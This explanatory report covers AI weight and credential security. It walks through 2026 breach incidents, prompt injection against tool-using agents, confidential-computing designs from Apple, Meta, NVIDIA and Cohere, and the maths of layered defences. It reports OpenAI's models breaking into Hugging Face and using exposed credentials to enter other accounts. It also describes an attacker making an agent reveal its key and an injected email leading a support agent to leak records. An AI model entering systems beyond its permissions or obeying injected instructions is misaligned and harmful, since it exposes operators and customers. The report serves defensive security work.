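Logging doesn't prevent a key policy change, and it leaves little time to react. At 10 gigabits per second, a terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to copy. If a thief has already copied the encrypted file, the theft is complete as soon as the KMS responds to the decryption request. Alerts on policy changes are far more useful if the approval program also waits an hour before applying each change, although this delays emergency changes too. The logs should go to an account that the monitored administrators can't alter.

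A log of key use is better at stopping slow thefts than fast ones. If an insider decrypts one extra checkpoint a week, the log records each decryption, and a reviewer who compares the log with scheduled jobs can catch the insider before they take the remaining checkpoints. After a break-in, the log also shows which weights the owner should treat as stolen.

### Making a stolen credential worth less

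Companies can also limit how long a credential works, where it exists and what it opens.

Short-lived credentials mainly protect against theft from old copies. A permanent key in a forgotten backup or public code repository works until somebody revokes it. The key that LiteLLM accidentally published in May 2026 still worked for its attacker in October. A one-hour credential would have been useless by that evening. AWS advises customers to use roles, which issue temporary credentials, instead of users with permanent ones. Temporary credentials don't stop an intruder who is still inside the system and can collect a new one every hour.

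A program also has to prove who it is before it gets a temporary credential, and if it does so with a stored password, the thief can take the password instead. Workload identity removes the stored secret:

1. The platform that starts the program knows which program it started.
2. The platform gives the program a signed statement of its identity, valid for a few minutes.
3. The cloud's identity service checks the signature and looks up which role that program may use.
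4. It returns a temporary credential for the role.

This prevents the theft of secrets from source code, configuration files and container images, because none are stored there. But anyone who takes over the running program can request the credential in its name. Microsoft recommends binding credentials to an approved, attested environment and to particular actions, which makes it harder to use a stolen credential for bulk data theft. A credential bound this way would fail on a thief's own computer, but an intruder inside the approved program could still use it for the permitted actions.

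Least privilege means giving each identity only the permissions its job needs. This limits what an attacker can do with a stolen credential. It is tedious to maintain because engineers notice missing permissions immediately but rarely notice unnecessary ones. Permissions can also grow without anyone deciding to add them. For example, Amazon's default permissions for key administrators include groups of actions, such as all those that begin with "Update", so administrators automatically get any matching action that AWS adds later.

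### What stolen credentials opened in 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reported a theft in its own systems. According to METR (2026), a researcher ran AI agents in March on a personal cloud machine, behind a login page. The application, largely written by AI, had a flaw that silently disabled the login, so it was open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, told an agent to reveal the key it used to access its model provider, and used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The provider had given METR the credits for free.

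METR didn't notice because its evaluations normally use huge amounts of computing and produce many odd errors, and because nobody was paying a bill. Such a key also couldn't be given a spending limit at the time. In response, METR revoked the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the machine, shortened the life of credentials and reduced various permissions. It also banned METR credentials on outside devices, began reviewing applications before staff make them public, and added spending alerts where possible.

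Least privilege worked here, because the researcher had no access to unreleased models or confidential data, and the stolen key gave access only to public models. A short-lived key would probably have helped less than a spending alert, because the attacker had also added their own way to log in to the machine and could have returned for a fresh key until METR shut it down.

Permissions were the bigger problem in the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that one shared credential belonged to a group with full administrative control of a cluster. Separate, narrower credentials would probably have slowed the intrusion.

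Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines, tightened the rules on what its clusters will run, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the exposed customer content was limited to five datasets that appear to concern the hacking test, plus operational records of search queries. OpenAI also found that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident.

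The breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, did more damage to other companies. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports that in early October, intruders used the company's internal credentials to reach customer accounts. They accessed secrets that some customers had stored there for evaluation jobs. Later that month, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The company said they ran "an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact", as quoted in Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

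The exposed material included billing records, parts of datasets and, for a few customers, unfinished model weights, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report from the Chinese outlet DoNews. Fireworks had no evidence that the intruders saw customers' prompts or answers. It replaced affected credentials and service accounts, removed excessive permissions, blocked the creation of unauthorised credentials, tightened network security and temporarily stopped customers from moving datasets in and out by themselves.

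The harm from the Fireworks breach spread through credentials that customers had given the company. Inc. Russia reports that the coding company Cursor said the attack on it began with an access key it had given Fireworks. The attacker then used other exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension. Uber had to notify nearly 150,000 drivers that their personal data had been stolen. Cursor could have limited the damage by giving Fireworks a credential that expired or had narrower permissions, but it couldn't have prevented the breach at Fireworks.

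Outsiders also got in through a vendor when they reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April. They reportedly used a contractor's credentials and guessed the model's location from the regular pattern in Anthropic's web addresses, according to PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview*. Anthropic said it had seen no sign of activity beyond the vendor's systems. The intruders could use the model but didn't take its weights.

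Many thieves seem to want only to use a company's language models. Security staff call hijacking and reselling this access "LLMjacking". Google's incident responders, whom Greig quotes, saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. Fireworks said its breaches were part of this wave. A spending limit caps these losses but does not protect datasets or weights from theft.

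### Agents that hold permissions

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to take actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and it needs permissions to do so. Guo and Tomlinson class agents as insiders for this reason, alongside employees and contractors. An important difference from employees is that text an agent reads can change what it does.

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the model will process, such as an email, a web page or a document. The model receives its owner's instructions and the attacker's text as one stream of words, and it may follow the attacker's. Microsoft advises designers to assume this will happen. Signing a document doesn't help much, because a signature shows where the document came from, and a genuine document can contain a harmful instruction.

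Suppose a shop's support agent can look up customer records, send email and give refunds. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to email other customers' records to an outside address. The agent's role is allowed to read records and send email, so the cloud permits each lookup and the email. The attack succeeds without a leaked credential or a failed access rule. Least privilege alone can't prevent this, because over a day the agent needs access to the record of any customer who might write in.

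Microsoft calls its remedy a "deterministic mediator", a fixed-rule gatekeeper outside the model that holds the credentials and checks each action the model suggests. It is ordinary software, so a persuasive sentence can't talk it into an exception. For the support agent, the rules might be:

- Look up only the customer whose request is open.
- Send email only to the address on that customer's record.
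- Refund at most $50 at a time, and at most 20 times an hour.

The attack now fails because the gatekeeper rejects lookups of other customers' records and the outside address. The gatekeeper can also request a temporary cloud credential with a session policy that covers only this customer's record. The cloud would then deny a wrong lookup even if the gatekeeper's check had a bug, provided no other policy directly granted that session access to the records.

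The main argument for such a gatekeeper is that it still works when the model fails. It only has to recognise the action, while filters that scan prompts for malicious instructions have to recognise the attack. Guo and Tomlinson recommend such filters along with access rules that depend on context. Microsoft presents the gatekeeper as a design pattern and gives no test results. How well it works in practice depends on how well a company can write the rules.

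An agent can still do harm while following good rules. In this example, an injected instruction could trigger up to $1,000 an hour in refunds that nobody is owed. The agent could also put something confidential from its own instructions into a permitted email to the attacker, who is the customer with the open request. Microsoft acknowledges that mediation doesn't make every permitted action safe. It advises having serious actions approved separately, but this works only if few actions need approval, because people who approve hundreds of routine requests a day tend to stop reading them.

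Rules are also much easier to write for an agent with a narrow job. A support agent needs perhaps a dozen actions, but a coding agent needs to run programs, and that single action covers almost anything a computer can do. Checking the coding agent's tool calls therefore adds little protection unless the machine it runs on has few permissions and little network access.

The gatekeeper holds credentials that used to be spread among several tools, which makes it attractive to attackers, and Microsoft says it should be protected and attested like the model. The agent also must not be able to change the gatekeeper's rules. Companies now use agents to manage cloud accounts, and an injected instruction could cause such an agent to loosen those rules or edit the policy on the key that protects the weights. An agent with administrative rights therefore needs an explicit denial for both actions, written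 in an account it can't change.

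## Complete designs from device to data centre

A permission rule for a key is only as reliable as the attestation check it depends on, and neither controls where a server sends its answers. Several companies have published designs that combine all these layers. Apple, Meta and Google use theirs to run AI models on requests from people's phones, while aiming to prevent their own staff from reading those requests. NVIDIA and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, have designs for cases where a vendor's secret model and a customer's secret documents must be on the same machine.

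### A phone's request in Apple's cloud

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The servers, which Apple calls nodes, originally all used Apple's own chips. A node has to read a request to answer it, so Apple needed a way to keep everyone else, including its own administrators, from reading it.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes most of the route, and Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, explain how the phone shows that it may use the service:

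1. The phone proves to an Apple identity service that it is eligible and receives a long-lived token. The service signs the token without seeing it, using a method called a blind signature, so it can't recognise the token later.
2. The phone exchanges the long-lived token for a batch of one-time tokens. A relay run by another company carries this exchange and the request that follows.
3. Apple's load balancer, which spreads requests across the servers, offers the phone a small set of nodes that are probably free.
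4. The phone checks each node's certificate and attestation. It accepts a node only if the measurements match a software release in a public log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the accepted nodes can decrypt it, attaches a one-time token and sends both through the relay.
6. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token. One of the nodes decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request.

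The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request. Apple's load balancer sees which model the request needs but not the address.

Several mechanisms stop a node from keeping the request. The inference program deletes it after answering, and the node regularly replaces the areas of memory that handle user data, in case something remained. The Secure Enclave, Apple's on-chip security processor, creates a new random key for the node's data storage at every restart and never saves it, so older data becomes unreadable. Apple's engineers can't log in to inspect a node, because it has no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Only logs and performance figures that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave the node. Apple locks down the whole server, whereas Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine from an untrusted host.

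Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might open a node and extract data from it. It tries to make this expensive and to prevent the attacker from choosing whose data they get. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch, and checks it again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. The load balancer doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer a particular person's requests to a captured node. Suppose Apple had 10,000 nodes and each phone encrypted its request for 50 of them. One captured node could then decrypt at most one request in 200, and the attacker couldn't choose whose. This protects a targeted journalist well, but users whose requests happen to reach that node still lose their privacy.

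### What outsiders can inspect, and what they found

Apple records the measurements of every production release in a log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, and promises to publish the software within 90 days. A phone may therefore trust a release before any outsider has read it, but Apple can't later deny having used it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes source code for some important parts of PCC, a research environment that runs the node software on a Mac, and rewards of up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs the attacker's own code. Apple (2026) has also published a SOC 3 report, the public summary of an outside audit of its controls over how it sets up PCC servers.

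Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on iPhones and Macs and found that it uses the documented protocol. They couldn't confirm that Apple's published source code produces the published programs, because Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds. They also found no sign that answers depended on a user's earlier requests. This is weak evidence that nodes delete requests, since a node could store a request without using it in later answers.

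Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found a more serious problem with the checks, which he describes in Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). The program that sets up a node at start-up unpacked downloaded files without checking where they would end up. An attacker who controlled the node's configuration could therefore plant files that the running system would later act on. Selmanaj redirected the node's activity logs to his own server. According to Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, the logs showed which app had sent a request, the type of task and the length of the text, but not the text itself.

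The leak was limited, and Selmanaj worked only in the research environment. More seriously, an altered node and a clean one looked the same in every attestation field he could inspect, according to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026). Attestation covered the installed software but not the extra files that changed its behaviour. Apple fixed the flaw and paid $150,000, the largest bounty it lists for an attack on request data from a privileged position on the network.

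Even complete measurements would leave open whether the measured code keeps user data private. Husain and Nguyen (2026) tested this in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* with a small imitation of PCC. They focused on Apple Reference Image, a feature that proves a photograph came from a real iPhone sensor and sends the raw picture to PCC for processing. They wrote two programs, put both in their test log, and gave each 27 photographs. Both programs passed attestation and returned identical pictures, but one also secretly kept a gradient, the list of numbers that training uses to adjust a model. From about 48 kilobytes of these numbers, the researchers reconstructed the 64-by-64-pixel input almost perfectly.

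Husain and Nguyen don't claim that Apple does this. Their test assumes that whoever approves releases has approved the leaking program, so it shows what a phone can't detect by itself. A researcher who examined the published program might find the extra code. The lack of reproducible builds therefore matters more, because reading compiled software is much slower than reading its source.

### WhatsApp's version

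Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask a model to summarise messages that Meta's servers otherwise can't read. *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (Meta, 2025) describes a design with anonymous credentials, a relay, a check against a public log, and servers that store no messages.

The main difference is that Meta bought its security hardware, AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, so it inherits the weaknesses that researchers have found in SEV-SNP. Meta also leaves more of the supervision to other companies. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Fastly runs the relay and its competitor Cloudflare keeps the log.

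The security firm Trail of Bits examined the system before its launch and found 28 issues, eight of them serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the main ones:

- The server loaded settings from a file that the measurement didn't cover. An insider at Meta could have used a setting to load malicious code without changing the attestation report. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain.
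- The hypervisor supplied tables describing the machine's hardware, and the measurement left these out too. False tables could have introduced a fake device with access to private memory. Meta's new boot loader checks them.
- The phone believed the firmware's own statement of its version. It now reads the version from a certificate that AMD has signed.
- The attestation report contained no random number from the phone, so an attacker who had once stolen a server's keys could have reused its report indefinitely. Each report now includes one.

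None of these was a flaw in the processor. Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It deliberately left the other eight unfixed, all of which Trail of Bits rated low or informational. The certificate check doesn't protect against an EPYC Milan chip whose secret seed has leaked. Meta also restricted which processors the system trusts and published the identities of approved hosts, which makes a key from a processor bought elsewhere much less useful.

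### Other companies' hardware and stored memory

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple still approves all the software. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that the two companies built an open-source host system for it so that outsiders can inspect the layer beneath the virtual machine.

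Apple supplements TDX by requiring attestation from at least two independent manufacturers' roots of trust for parts that could leak user data if compromised. It also keeps a public-style, append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. These are sensible responses to the forged Intel reports of TEE.fail, because a forger would now also need a second manufacturer's attestation and, if phones enforce the ledger strictly, a listed machine. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during the summer preview, so the earliest requests had less protection than the full design provides.

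Keeping no user data between requests is becoming harder as AI assistants take on longer tasks. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced that Google's equivalent service would gain a memory that works across a user's devices. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) explains that only the user's devices will hold the keys. When the model needs the memory, an enclave will briefly decrypt it, update it and encrypt it again. The contents of Apple's security guide, as copied by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, now list an agent with "bounded cross-request state".

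Stored memory gives an attacker more data to steal. An attacker who takes over a stateless server sees the requests that pass through it, but one who takes over an enclave while it has a user's memory open could also read what that user told the assistant months earlier.

### A vendor's model on a customer's server

A bank may want to use a vendor's secret model while keeping its documents in its own building. For such cases, NVIDIA publishes a reference design that other companies can build from. One version runs the model in a confidential virtual machine. The other puts each group of containers in its own small confidential virtual machine, so that companies can keep using Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers across many servers.

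NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* together describe how the weights get from the owner's store to the GPU:

1. The model provider encrypts the weights and writes a release policy that lists the approved measurements. The encrypted file can then travel to the bank by any route.
2. The bank's administrators start the approved virtual machine on a server with a confidential GPU.
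3. A program inside the virtual machine sends evidence from the processor and the GPU to a key broker outside. The broker passes it to a verification service, which may send the GPU's part to NVIDIA.
4. If the evidence passes, the broker fetches the model's key from a key management service and releases it to the virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU through a protected session.

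The bank's administrators can start, stop and move the virtual machine, but shouldn't be able to read the weights. The model provider has no access to the bank's network, databases or logs. The bank decides who may send requests, where answers go and what traffic may leave.

NVIDIA states plainly what the virtual machine version does not protect against:

- a malicious virtual machine image from the model provider
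- a vulnerability in the inference program
- an application that records prompts in its own logs
- a compromised administrator of the verification or key-release service
- side channels and physical attacks
- an operator who switches off the machine or blocks its network

NVIDIA also excludes connections between applications from the container version, so applications have to encrypt them themselves, and it requires suitable confidential storage. It says the design doesn't apply to software-only enclaves.

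The exclusion of physical attacks matters most to the model provider, because the customer has the server in its own building. The malicious image matters most to the bank, because the encryption that hides the weights from the bank also hides what the vendor's program does with the bank's documents. The bank can limit the damage by blocking outgoing connections. These network limits protect the customer's data, whereas the cap around a Weight Enclave in the draft SL5 standard protects the model. NVIDIA suggests that the parties agree on signed files, measured builds and permitted network paths, and that they add source-code review or an outside audit for sensitive uses. A bank should insist on a review or an audit, because the vendor's signature doesn't protect it from a malicious vendor.

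### Cohere's encrypted service

Cohere uses many of the same parts for a different purpose. Its Model Vault Encrypted runs on dedicated machines that Cohere operates, not on the customer's own servers, and its main promise is that Cohere can't read the customer's prompts or answers.

According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the enclave creates its own encryption keys. The customer's software checks the enclave's attestation through a service run by Intel, and doesn't connect if the machine isn't genuine or runs unexpected code. It then encrypts each request so that only the enclave can decrypt it. Cohere uses Oblivious HTTP for this, the protocol behind Apple's and Meta's relays. Here the protocol mainly keeps the load balancer from reading requests. It doesn't hide the customer's identity from Cohere, which already knows whose dedicated vault it is.

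Cohere's *Security Model* lists four remaining risks: side channels, attacks that need deep physical access, observers who see the timing and size of requests or which model they call, and an operator who stops the service. Cohere also acknowledges that some of the chip makers' and cloud provider's firmware is closed-source. Customers can use attestation to check that this firmware is genuine and which version it is, but they can't read its source code. Cohere says its own build system and container images are open-source and that others can reproduce the build, which would give its customers a check that Apple's users lack.

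### The designs side by side

The Apple column describes PCC on Apple's own chips.

| | Apple PCC | Meta Private Processing | NVIDIA reference design | Cohere Model Vault Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should be unable to read the secrets | Apple's staff, the relay, intruders in the data centre | Meta's staff, its suppliers, other users | The customer's administrators (weights) and the model provider (customer's databases and logs) | Cohere, the cloud provider, other tenants |
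| Root of trust | Apple's chips | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | A processor with enclave support and an NVIDIA GPU | An Intel or AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU |
| What attestation covers | The node's software, compared with a public log | The virtual machine's software, compared with an outside log | The virtual machine and the GPU, compared with the model provider's approved values | The virtual machine, its workload and the GPU, checked by Intel's service |
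| Who holds the keys | Each node has its own, and the phone chooses which nodes can decrypt | The phone and the enclave, for one session | A key-release authority, until the enclave passes the check | The enclave, which creates them itself |
| Network limits | The relay hides addresses, and only approved logs leave | The relay hides addresses, and only filtered logs leave | The customer's gateway and rules on outgoing traffic | The load balancer and network carry only encrypted requests |
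| What users still have to trust | Apple's chips and release approvals, and the relay's independence | AMD, NVIDIA, Meta's code reviews, and the relay and log operators | The chip makers, the key-release authority and the program in the enclave | The chip makers, Intel's checking service, the build system and the customer's own computers |

### Where one layer hands over to the next

The designs are most exposed where one layer accepts something that another has checked.

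**From the device to the network.** The phone user's privacy depends on the relay and the cloud operator not combining their records, and on every user receiving the same encryption keys. A server that gave one person a unique key could recognise that person's requests regardless of what the relay hid. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports a medium-severity version of this problem, in which changing the keys could reveal users' identities.

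Anonymous tokens also have a drawback: if a token doesn't identify a device, the service can't detect when someone else is using it. Researchers at Ohio State University showed this with an attack called Serpent, according to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* (2026). Malware on a victim's Mac copied the tokens after the user clicked "Allow" on a system prompt. A second Mac, which Apple had temporarily blocked for sending too many requests, then used them to regain access. The attacker could also use up the victim's daily allowance, and the relay prevented Apple from tracing the traffic.

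Dittmar and colleagues found related gaps on Apple's side. The servers accepted tokens from a different device, accepted a "one-time" token between two and five times, and didn't check the signature on the long-lived token. An extra value stored with each token could also link a user's requests to each other, although only the node that processes the request receives all the information needed to do this. None of these flaws let an attacker read someone else's prompts. They mostly let people use the service without permission, which is a reasonable trade-off for anonymity as long as Apple can still limit abuse.

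The phone checks the node that receives its request, but that node may need others to finish the task. Apple's guide describes "transitive trust", in which nodes check each other's attestation on the phone's behalf. The phone relies on the first node to do this check correctly. Meta's virtual machines connect to each other using the same attested connections that phones use.

**From the processor to the GPU.** The weights are safe only if the GPU that passed the check is the one that receives them. Apple's chips avoid much of this problem because the GPU is on the same chip as the processor. NVIDIA's and Cohere's designs rely on software in the virtual machine to open a protected session with the right GPU, so the measurement has to cover that software. TEE.fail exploited this link between the virtual machine and the GPU with a borrowed GPU report.

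**From the enclave to the key service.** This join relies on the approved values being correct and on nobody having loosened the release policy. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the risks it doesn't cover. If the bank hosts a model on its own server and also runs the key broker, its administrators could loosen the policy. The model provider should run the broker itself or choose an independent company to run it, although the bank then depends on that service whenever its server needs the key.

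Each Apple phone encrypts its requests only for nodes whose software is in a public log, so it doesn't need a central key service. An intruder therefore has no single policy to edit, but someone at Apple who can approve a release has similar power over every phone. Apple guards against that person by requiring the release to appear in the log, where outsiders can find it and examine the software, possibly some weeks after phones have started to trust it.

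## Whether the layers fail independently

Anyone who can edit a key's policy, or approve a software release for every phone, can defeat several layers at once. Whether several imperfect layers add up to strong protection depends on how easily attackers can find such shortcuts. The usual argument for layering has three steps:

1. An attacker has to defeat every layer.
2. The layers fail independently, so getting past one makes it no easier to get past another.
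3. The chance of defeating them all is therefore the separate chances multiplied together.

Suppose a company has four layers and each fails one time in ten. If the layers fail independently, all four fail together one time in 10,000.

### Layers off the attacker's path

The multiplication should include only the layers that the attacker has to pass. An intruder who edits a key's policy can decrypt the weights on any computer, so the enclave and its attestation drop out, leaving only the protections on the administrator's login and the encrypted file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows the same effect in a simulated AI service. Four layers together cut direct prompt injection from 40 to 6 percent, but only access control stopped unauthorised retrieval of documents.

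With some protections that look like layers, a single failure is enough to expose the weights. On most confidential GPU systems, the weights are unencrypted in both the CPU enclave and the GPU. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak would be 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Extra copies also raise the risk. If 100 servers hold the weights and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in is 63 percent.

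### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

A shared cause is a single event that defeats several layers together. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, gives a simple formula for two safety barriers at a particle accelerator. Extended to any number of layers, it is

chance that all fail = c + (1 − c) × product of the separate chances

where c is the chance that the shared cause defeats every layer. With four layers that each fail one time in ten and a shared cause of 2 percent, the result is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 2 percent. That is 200 times worse than the estimate without a shared cause.

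| Layers, each failing one time in ten | No shared cause | Shared cause of 2% | Shared cause of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% | 1.10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% | 0.20% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% | 0.11% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% | 0.10% |

When there is a 2 percent chance that a shared cause defeats every layer, adding a fifth layer barely changes the total chance of failure. Three layers with a 0.1 percent chance of shared failure are a tenth as likely to fail as five layers with a 2 percent chance. After the first few layers, a company therefore gains more from removing shared causes than from adding layers.

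These percentages are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, concede that past data are almost no help in predicting a one-off attack by a hostile government. They still defend using probabilities to express how strongly someone believes a system will hold, because the calculation exposes assumptions that others can challenge. The assumption that layers fail independently is especially doubtful here, because attackers look for shared failures, which in an accelerator happen by accident.

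### Where the shared causes are

The enclave, its attestation report and the release of the key to the model weights can fail together because they rely on secrets in one chip maker's processors. TEE.fail and BadFuse each extracted such secrets. An attacker who has them can forge a report and obtain the key without defeating anything else.

A single cloud administrator's login may control the network rules, the storage, the key policy and the logs that would reveal a change to any of them.

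A single build system may produce the enclave program, the gatekeeper that checks an agent's actions and the monitoring software. An intruder who controls that system, as one did at LiteLLM, can weaken all three through ordinary updates.

**One GPU driver.** Every container on a machine depends on it, and GPUBreach used its errors to get past the IOMMU as well.

**The same staff.** A team that misunderstands how a service works may repeat the mistake in its firewall rules, permissions and alerts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. People with similar training made similar mistakes in the same hard places. The paper argues that the problem is worse when related AI models write, defend and test the software.

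### Skilled attackers defeat more than one layer

Layers can fail together even if they share no component, because some attackers are better at everything. Littlewood and Strigini give the formula for two defences, A and B:

chance that both fail = (A's average) × (B's average) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the attacks that get past A also tend to get past B. Suppose nine attackers in ten are amateurs, who beat any given layer 1 percent of the time, and one in ten is an expert, who beats it 91 percent of the time. Each layer then fails 10 percent of the time on average. Two layers fail together 8.3 percent of the time, of which 1 point is the product of their failure rates and 7.3 points are the covariance. Four layers fail together 6.9 percent of the time, almost always against an expert.

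Measurements of software filters show the same pattern. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested filters that check AI agents' actions. Two language models together missed 5.2 percent of dangerous actions, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if they failed independently, while a language model paired with fixed rules came close to the predicted rate. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the difficulty of each harmful request explained 71 percent of the association between defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Neither result gives a figure for firewalls or enclaves, but they suggest pairing defences that work in different ways. According to *Defense in Depth* (2019), extra defences make up for poor quality less well the more often defences fail together.

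### Which layers stand against whom

Averaging over all attackers hides these differences, so a designer should count the layers separately for each attacker. In the table, "weak" means that a published attack or incident has defeated the layer in a comparable position, and "gone" means that the attacker already controls it. The marks are judgements for systems with current updates and sensible settings.

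| Layer | Remote criminal | Fellow tenant | Operator's insider | Holder of the device | Top state service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified start-up | Stands | Stands | Weak (BadFuse) | Weak (voltage attacks) | Weak |
| Enclave and attestation | Stands | Stands | Weak (TEE.fail, DDRop) | Weak (TEE.fail, DDRop) | Weak |
| Signed code and model files | Weak (LiteLLM) | Weak on a shared GPU (GPUBreach) | Falls with the enclave | Falls with verified start-up | Weak |
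| Separation between tenants | Stands | Weak on a shared GPU (GPUThor) | Gone | Absent | Weak |
| Network zones and outgoing limits | Stands | Stands | Gone, unless the owner runs them | Absent | Partly stands |
| Permissions and key policy | Weak (Fireworks AI) | Stands | Gone, unless the owner runs the key service | Stands | Weak |

Four layers defend against the remote criminal, but a stolen administrator login may let the criminal bypass most of them. A fellow tenant is the easiest attacker to stop because giving each customer a separate GPU fixes both weak entries.

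An insider at the operator is much harder to stop. No layer holds up on its own against someone who runs the host and can open the server, and the owner's best defences are the ones the operator doesn't run. Against someone who has the device, only the cloud permissions still work, and they protect the maker's other systems but not the weights inside the device.

A state service can combine the other four roles, for example by bribing an insider and buying the same hardware to practise on. It may also know of unpublished flaws. The limit on outgoing data still partly works against it, because that limit depends more on the size of the weights than on secrecy, but it can't stop a courier from carrying them out.

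### Making the layers less alike

Buying hardware from two makers helps when an attacker has to defeat both. The draft SL5 standard's pair of encryptors works this way, as does Apple's requirement for attestation from two manufacturers. Pairing an AMD processor with an NVIDIA GPU doesn't help, because a break in either can expose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the CPU enclave. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own isolation, so nobody has to trust the CPU.

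Using encryptors from two makers doesn't remove every shared cause of failure. The same engineer may configure both, and according to the official guidance that the draft builds on, more variety can also cause more mistakes.

Splitting a key between parties means that no single administrator holds all of it. If the key is 71, the owner can pick a random number, say 38, keep it, and give the other party 33. Adding the two restores 71. If sums keep only their last two digits, either number alone is compatible with every possible key, so a thief who steals one learns nothing about the key. The same method works for real keys, which are far longer. Thiergart and colleagues propose this kind of split, or an approval process that needs several people, for operations on protected models.

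The two halves still have to be combined somewhere, usually in an enclave, and whoever breaks that enclave gets the whole key. The parties can also fail together if both run the same check on an attestation report, because one forged report then gets past both. It would be better for one party to check the chip against a list of approved machines and the other to check proof of the server's location. Littlewood and Strigini call this "tailored diversity", in which each defence is strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

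Each layer delays the attacker, which gives defenders time to detect the intrusion. Suppose an intruder needs ten months on average to defeat a layer and keeps every gain. Four layers then last 40 months on average, but the intruder eventually gets through, and the chance of a breach can't be found by multiplying the layers' individual chances of failure.

Suppose the defender notices the intruder after five months on average and throws them out, so that they have to start again. If the chances of defeating a layer and of being noticed both stay constant over time, the intruder defeats a layer before being noticed one time in three, and all four layers one time in 81. If the defender takes one month on average to notice, the chance of defeating all four falls to one in 14,641. Much of the protection attributed to the layers in the simple argument therefore comes from detection.

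The response also has to be fast enough. Sakharov compares the total time needed to detect a fault, decide, send the signal and act with the time left before the damage is irreversible. If there is too little time, only a passive barrier can help. No alarm can stop the theft of a key in time, but copying the weights through a capped connection is slow enough to allow a response. The cap in the draft SL5 standard holds even if nobody notices the copying.

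Detection has practical limits too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring may not keep up with the data rates of AI systems, and that isolating machines wastes expensive computing time. An operator may therefore hesitate to isolate machines when an alarm is ambiguous, and an intruder who controls the logs may never set off an alarm.

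### Whether SL5 is attainable

RAND asks for eight independent layers at SL5. If each failed one time in ten, all eight would fail together one time in 100 million. If there were also a 1 percent chance that a foreign intelligence service recruited someone with power over all of them, the chance of all eight failing would be about 1 percent. Much of the disagreement about SL5 is over whether anyone can make the chance of such a recruitment small.

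The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, thinks reaching SL5 is possible. The group began in March 2025, and that May Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described its aim as giving American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. The target in the draft is now 2028/2029, with companies able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* expects that, without a special effort, AI will automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

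The Task Force also doubts that companies can do it alone. According to the draft, they may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers to vet their staff well enough. The draft also does not settle whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, since chip makers need years to add security features.

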